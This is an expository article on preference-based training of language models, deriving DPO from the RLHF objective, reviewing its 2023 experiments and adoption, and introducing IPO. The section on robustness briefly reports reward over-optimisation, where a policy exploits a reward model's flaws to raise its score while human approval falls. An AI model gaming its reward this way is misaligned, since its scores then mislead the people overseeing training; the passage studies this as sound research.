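# Making Direct Preference Optimization robust while keeping it a simple supervised method

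## Learning from human preferences before 2023

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure that needs several neural networks and a constant supply of new answers from the model. DPO instead uses a single classification loss on a fixed data set. Wrong labels, small samples and differences between training and use can all degrade its results, and a good deal of later work tries to fix this without reintroducing the complexity of RLHF. This section starts with RLHF because DPO takes its model of human choice, its objective and its reference model from it.

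### From tokens to answers

A language model works in tokens, which are pieces of text: "learning" may be one token, or two, "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, a formula that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

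$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. An answer of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003, so in practice everyone uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −10.5). Long answers get tiny probabilities however good they are. In reinforcement learning a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and for a language model the policy is simply this distribution over answers, $\pi$.

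A language model pretrained on raw text continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers by minimising $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The loss counts only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3 (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

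SFT has weaknesses that more data would not obviously fix. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that its loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. The loss also pushes the model to assign probability to every demonstration, including poor ones.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

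Comparisons supply the missing information about which answers are better than others. A preference pair is a prompt and two answers, with a label marking the one a person preferred. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is about how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer is to apologize, give a reasonable explanation and offer a new date. The other is to tell the professor that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

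People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one or to score answers consistently with other labellers. Once labellers have read the answers, they can also produce many pairs with little extra effort. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

To get from choices to numbers, most of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

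$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. No finite difference gives 100%. The formula follows exactly if a person perceives each reward with some random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

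Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes nothing. Both OpenAI teams therefore fixed the zero point by setting the average reward of the human-written answers to zero.

The model also assumes that the labels reflect one consistent ordering, but a group of people may not have one. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three people and three answers. The first person ranks the answers C, A, B; the second B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

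Real labels are noisy too, even when they come from trained people. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in the earlier summarisation project the researchers themselves agreed on 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and people chose independently, 73% agreement would imply that each person picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. About one label in six would then go against the majority. This calculation is a simplification, because actual data sets mix easy pairs with near ties.

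### Training the reward model

The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number where the old one output token probabilities. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the labelled pairs. This is ordinary supervised classification. A pair in the right order with a difference of 1 contributes a loss of 0.31, and the same pair in the wrong order contributes 1.31. The pull on the network's parameters is strongest for the pairs that it currently gets wrong, and some of those are pairs whose label is wrong.

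Reward model scores are useful but imperfect. In cross-validation on InstructGPT data, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1%. Their reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

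### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from this starting point to increase its reward.

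KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, a policy with the same split has a divergence of 0. A 90/10 split raises the divergence to 0.37, and a policy that always gives the same answer has a divergence of 0.69.

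The order of the two distributions matters. The sum weights each answer by its probability under the policy, so the penalty is large when the policy favours an answer that is nearly impossible under the reference model, and small when it drops one that is likely under the reference model. Reversing the order gives the forward KL divergence, which would be infinite for the policy that drops one of the two answers.

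Stiennon and colleagues included the KL term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its output similar to the reward model's training text, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the idea of regularising with a copy of the initial model to Jaques and colleagues (2019).

### One step of PPO

A language model generates text by picking discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through that choice, so ordinary supervised training cannot maximise this objective directly. The standard tool was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that repeats four operations.

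The policy first generates answers to a batch of prompts. These prompts need no human labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000 of them.

The reward model then gives each finished answer a single score. The reference model also computes a probability for every token, and for each token the algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. A 200-token answer thus receives 200 small adjustments and one reward at the end.

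A single score at the end of an answer does not show which tokens contributed to it. A third network, the value network (or critic), estimates at each point in the answer how much reward is still to come. The simplest measure of a token's contribution, its *advantage*, is the reward at that token plus the estimate after it, minus the estimate before it. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.9 when a token appears, and the token has no reward or penalty of its own, its advantage is 0.5, which means the answer is going better than expected. PPO implementations usually combine these differences over several tokens.

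Finally the policy's parameters change. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good token gains nothing more once its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12. The value network learns at the same time, by reducing the squared error of its estimates. Then the loop begins again with new answers from the changed policy. Clipping restrains the policy relative to the latest batch, whereas the KL term restrains it relative to the SFT model where training began.

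### What the procedure costs

PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. If they are all the same size, together they need close to four times the memory of the policy alone. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "Four-Model Bottleneck" and adds that models above seven billion parameters often need to be split across devices. The networks can differ in size, however. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model of 175 billion could be unstable.

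Reinforcement learning takes time as well as memory, because the policy must write complete answers in every round of training. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) on reinforcement learning for a model of 6.7 billion parameters, in addition to thousands of hours of labelling.

Tuning is hard because the parts depend on one another. A poor value estimate produces wrong advantages, which push the policy in a wrong direction, and that policy then generates the next batch of answers. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because, when it shared them with the policy, its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that attempts often fail repeatedly, and that success requires, among other things, an accurate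 reward model and a careful hyperparameter search. Some later algorithms drop the value network, one of the four networks, and compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. They still have to generate answers during training.

People accepted these difficulties because the results were good. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In the summarisation work, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

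### Four meanings of "robust"

The word "robust" covers at least four properties in this field, and a training method can have one of them without the rest.

Tolerance of wrong labels is the most literal kind of robustness. If a shopper means to give a leaking kettle one star but rates a toaster by mistake, the error should not lower the toaster's overall rating much. In RLHF, such errors enter through the reward model, and the KL term cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates this kind of noise from heterogeneity, where people want different things, and from distinguishability, which is how clearly the two answers differ. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a mistaken label and a minority preference look the same in the data.

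Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model is trained in and those it is used in. The prompts, the style of the answers, or the people whose preferences count may change. Some shifts do little harm. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The smaller model agreed with them 62.4% of the time.

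Preference data that covers too few of the possible answers can cause trouble even if users ask exactly the questions that appeared in training. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible answers. The reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives the third none, and the only label prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on this pair, so it can reach its minimum while the policy gives probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. The RLHF objective rules this out because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real reference models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is usually finite and only discourages this outcome.

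Optimising a policy too hard against an imperfect reward model can raise its score without improving its outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with different values of beta and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human approval fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, a policy that exploits a reward model's flaws may produce nonsensical text.

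The KL term is the standard defence against a faulty reward, though the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against a less accurate "proxy". At a given distance from the initial model, policies trained with a KL penalty scored no better on the gold reward than policies trained without one. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would have. This result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, according to the paper. If it holds more widely, a larger beta limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward.

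## May 2023: DPO turns preference training into classification

The KL penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model gives the RLHF objective an exact solution. Nobody can compute that solution directly for a language model, so PPO approaches it by generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the solution without computing it. Their method, DPO, uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model, which turns training into classification on preference pairs.

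### The optimal policy

Take one prompt $x$. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers, and so is the expected reward, so both fit inside a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

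$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not generally sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their total fixes that. The total is the *partition function*,

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

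which does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself.

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. With a beta of 0.1, the better answer's odds rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and the optimal policy gives it 88%. With a beta of 0.5, it gets only 60%.

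Rafailov and colleagues credit the closed form to earlier papers, the oldest a 2007 paper on robot control. It was hard to use because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens.

### The partition function cancels

The new step was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

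$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The left-hand term on the right side, beta times the log-ratio, is the *implicit reward*. A policy assigns one to every answer whether or not anybody has trained a reward model. The remaining term is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

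$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

Everything here is a probability that a language model can compute for a given answer. It remains to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and to choose the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. Writing $m$ for the *margin*, the difference between the two implicit rewards, the DPO loss is

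$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the *log-ratio gap*. The loss is the one used to train a reward model, with the margin in place of the difference between two scores.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewriting the reward in this way does not limit which preferences the policy can represent, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can. DPO also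 extends to rankings of three or more answers through the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry.

The theorem concerns what a policy can represent, but a finite data set may not determine the right policy, as in the earlier example with three answers and one label. Also, when a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training has no natural stopping point.

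Rafailov and colleagues use the same algebra to suggest why PPO can be unstable. Leaving $\log Z(x)$ out of the reward does not change the optimal policy, but it can make the gradient estimates very noisy. Unlike DPO, PPO needs a value network or some other baseline to reduce that noise.

### The gradient and its weight

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

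The bracket raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

Partway through training with beta at 0.1, a pair might have a log-ratio of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then assigns the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth. The log-ratio gap is 2 − (−3) = 5, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474, and the weight is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378.

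| State of the pair | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (policy equals reference model) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| The worked pair | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| The worked pair with its label reversed | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| A wide margin in the right order | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| The same with its label reversed | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

As in reward-model training, a wrong label produces a larger gradient than a correct one once the policy ranks the pair correctly. The difference grows as the policy improves on similar pairs.

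The gradient in the main text of the DPO paper is correct, but the derivation in the appendix swaps the two answers, which would give the pair in the worked example a weight of 0.622.

Beta scales the margin. With a beta of 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076, so the pair would contribute little to the gradient. A larger beta therefore makes the loss flatten while the policy is still near the reference model. The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so it influences training only through the weight.

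The weight is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried "unlikelihood" training, which raises the log probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. This method keeps lowering the probability of a rejected answer, however unlikely it already is. On summarisation it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times, and they left it out of their larger experiments.

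### Five conditions for a simple method

Later repairs to DPO usually claim to preserve its simplicity, so it helps to fix what that means. Rafailov and colleagues emphasise that DPO needs no separate reward model, no sampling from the model during fine-tuning and hardly any tuning of settings. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, set out to repair DPO while keeping what they call its "simple supervised nature". Neither paper gives a formal definition, but their claims yield five conditions:

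1. Training uses a fixed data set.
2. The model generates no text during training.
3. Nobody has to train a second network, such as a reward model or a value network.
4. There is one differentiable loss, and ordinary gradient descent minimises it.
5. The method has few new settings, and its cost is nearly the same as that of plain DPO.

Methods can meet these conditions to different degrees. Fisch and colleagues train a reward model, which violates the third condition. However, they score all the answers once, before training the policy, and this scoring is easy to split across machines. Training the policy then looks almost the same as in plain DPO.

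DPO still needs the reference model, but only to compute two log probabilities per pair. These never change, so one pass over the data before training can compute and store them, and the reference model need not be in memory during training. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that this cuts peak memory by about 50%. Each training step then computes the policy's log probabilities for the two answers, subtracts, and updates the parameters. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

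DPO also leaves the work of producing and labeling answers outside the training loop. Rafailov and colleagues recommend generating the answers with the reference model. Public data sets often contain answers from another model, and for those they suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the answers in the pairs.

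Liu and colleagues describe three other attempts from the same period to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF trains the model to raise the log probability of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one by a fixed amount, and adds an SFT term. RRHF and PRO learn from rankings of several answers, but their losses use scores from a reward model. SLiC-HF is roughly as simple as DPO by the five conditions, but DPO's loss was also derived from the objective that RLHF was already using.

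### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods on three tasks.

The most controlled task was to continue IMDb film reviews so that they came out positive. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how well each method did. They used a fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model, to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs of continuations for each opening. They then did 22 training runs across the methods, varying how closely each run held the policy to the reference model, and recorded reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

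DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat versions of PPO that used the classifier's true score as their reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from how well each one optimised it, and a better PPO implementation might have narrowed the gap. The labels were free of noise because the same classifier labelled the pairs and judged the results.

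The summarisation task, TL;DR, used Reddit posts and the human preferences that OpenAI's earlier summarisation project had collected. All the fine-tuning methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues write that they did not meaningfully tune beta, although they used 0.5 for this task and 0.1 elsewhere.

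They also asked volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare the two methods directly. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. With a sample of that size, the uncertainty is at least six percentage points either way, and probably more because most comparisons had two judges, so the judgments were not independent. The result favours DPO but doesn't establish how large its advantage is.

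The third task was dialogue. The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a data set of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the test set, with GPT-4 as the judge. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Rafailov and colleagues used this sampling method as a substitute for PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned Pythia. The dialogue results are therefore weak evidence of how DPO compares with a well-trained PPO policy.

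In the only test of distribution shift, the summarisation policies, trained on Reddit posts, summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%; at temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO does not use. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one change of subject matter, and both policies lost most of their comparisons with the reference summaries.

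### GPT-4 as judge, and the open questions

Most of these win rates depend on GPT-4, whose verdicts varied with the wording of the prompt. In a comparison where people favoured DPO 58% to 42%, GPT-4 gave DPO only 47% when asked which summary better covered the important points. When the prompt also asked for conciseness, DPO's share rose to 54%, which reversed the winner. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main summarisation results because it matched people more closely. GPT-4 was still a reasonable substitute for human judges, since it agreed with individual judges about as often as they agreed with one another (67% against 65% for this comparison).

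In one example from the paper, both the data set's label and GPT-4's judgment are wrong. The prompt asks for 7 plus 2, and the data set marks "11" as the preferred answer. The DPO policy answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate.

The largest model in the experiments had 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would work on models orders of magnitude larger. They also asked whether its policies generalise to new conditions as well as those trained with an explicit reward model, and whether a DPO policy could label its own answers to make use of unlabelled prompts. DPO's win rate on dialogue dipped slightly late in training, and they could not tell whether this was an early sign of over-optimisation. None of the experiments varied the share of wrong labels.

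### From Zephyr to Llama 3

Adoption of DPO took several months. When the paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, and most open chat models had only gone through SFT. Lambert, who worked on two of the first prominent DPO models, recalls that it took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well.

The first of these models was Zephyr, built by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Hugging Face. They started with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used no human labels. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written answers scored by GPT-4. They took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

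Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, Meta's RLHF model with 70 billion parameters, scored 6.86. Zephyr did slightly worse than Llama 2 Chat on AlpacaEval, another chat test, and was weak at mathematics and code. GPT-4 provided both the training preferences and the grades, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour models trained on its output.

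They also tested which stages were necessary. SFT alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding one pass of DPO over the preference data raised this to 7.00. More SFT on just the preferred answers, instead of DPO, lowered the score to 6.19, so the gain did not come simply from seeing good answers. DPO without any earlier SFT scored 4.76, and the model failed to learn the conversation format.

After one epoch of DPO, the model classified every training pair as labeled, including any that were labeled wrongly. This is a sign of severe overfitting, yet the best model came from three epochs. The overfitting did no visible damage on these benchmarks, although they could not show how well a model trained on cleaner data would have done.

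The following month, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, scaled DPO to 70 billion parameters with Tulu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They chose DPO for "the simplicity of its implementation" and were surprised that Zephyr's settings, including a very low learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, worked at every size. The largest run took about a week on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips.

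For the 70-billion-parameter model, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues say chat improved "without degrading model capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the multilingual result. A policy could evidently improve on conversations like those in its preference data while getting worse at another task.

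Meta then used DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. That is one company's experience, and later comparisons have often favoured training on fresh samples.

Llama 3's training as a whole was still not simple, because DPO replaced the reinforcement learning stage but not the reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using preference data both for DPO and to train a reward model, which then selected good answers for SFT. The DPO stage was convenient in at least one way, since Meta trained it only on short texts and saw no loss in the model's handling of long documents, as long as the SFT model already handled them well. The team suspected that this was because DPO took fewer training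 steps than SFT.

By November 2024, some developers were combining DPO with reinforcement learning. The checkpoints released with *Tulu 3* (2024), at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, show that DPO came after SFT and before a final round of reinforcement learning.

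## October 2023: preferences that look certain, and IPO's bounded target

After Zephyr's policy had classified every training pair as labelled, training could still lower DPO's loss by widening the margin between the two answers in each pair. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind explained why beta does not prevent this and proposed a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The paper first appeared in October 2023, five months after DPO.

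### One label looks like certainty

Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference that produces this split is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so that is the right margin. If DPO had thousands of labels for this pair and 80% of them favoured A, it would learn this margin, because overshooting increases the average loss. The loss is 0.50 at a margin of 1.39 and 1.01 at a margin of 5.

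Few data sets have thousands of labels for one pair. If three people judge this pair, each with an 80% chance of choosing A, all three choose A 51% of the time (0.8 cubed). A then appears to win every comparison, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.22 at a margin of 1.39 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, with no minimum at any finite margin. A single label per pair is common, and it makes every preference look unanimous. For one in five pairs like this one, that label favours B.

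Increasing beta does not prevent this. A margin of 1.39 means a log-ratio gap of 13.9 when beta is 0.1 and 1.39 when beta is 1, but an infinite margin means an infinite gap at any beta, so the optimal policy still gives B a probability of zero.

RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, and in theory it fails in the same way. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum, even if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. They suggest that RLHF does better in practice because its reward models underfit. Developers regularise these models, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL term can balance them. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this partly accidental protection. The explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not test it.

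Real DPO runs also stop long before the margin becomes infinite. Once the margin is large, each further increase of 0.69 roughly halves a pair's weight in the gradient, so the margin grows more slowly and early stopping can limit it. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that nothing constrains the policy during training. With early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the two objectives can lead to different policies. In a small synthetic test, the distance between those policies grew as the penalty became stronger. DPO may still work well under such constraints, but its derivation from RLHF would no longer explain why.

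### The Ψ-PO objective

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way RLHF and DPO turn a preference probability into a reward. They define a family of objectives called Ψ-preference optimization, or Ψ-PO:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the data set. The coefficient $\tau$ plays the same role as beta. The function $\Psi$ converts a probability of winning into a reward and can be any function that never decreases.

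Choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives RLHF and DPO. The log-odds undo the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model and leave $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ turns this into $r(y)$ minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the best policy.

IPO takes its name from the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$, which leaves the probability as it is.

| Probability of winning | Log-odds (RLHF, DPO) | Identity (IPO) |
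|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 91% | 2.31 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

With log-odds, a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, but with the identity function it counts for almost nothing. An answer's reward under IPO is its average win rate against answers from $\mu$, so it cannot exceed 1 even if the answer wins every comparison in the data.

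*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its training methods on IPO and cites this bound as the reason IPO avoids DPO's over-optimisation. IPO also doesn't need a Bradley-Terry model, so it can handle cyclic preferences sensibly. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, each answer wins half of its comparisons on average, so IPO's best policy is the unchanged reference model.

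### From win rates to a squared loss

The KL-regularised objective has the same closed-form solution as before, with the average win rate in place of the reward. Comparing two answers cancels the partition function again. Writing $h$ for the log-ratio gap and $p^*(y\succ\mu)$ for the average win rate, the optimal policy satisfies

$$h(y,y')=\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

for every pair. Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody knows the win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can replace them:

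$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(h(y,y')-\frac{I(y,y')}{\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $I(y,y')$ is 1 if the person preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise.

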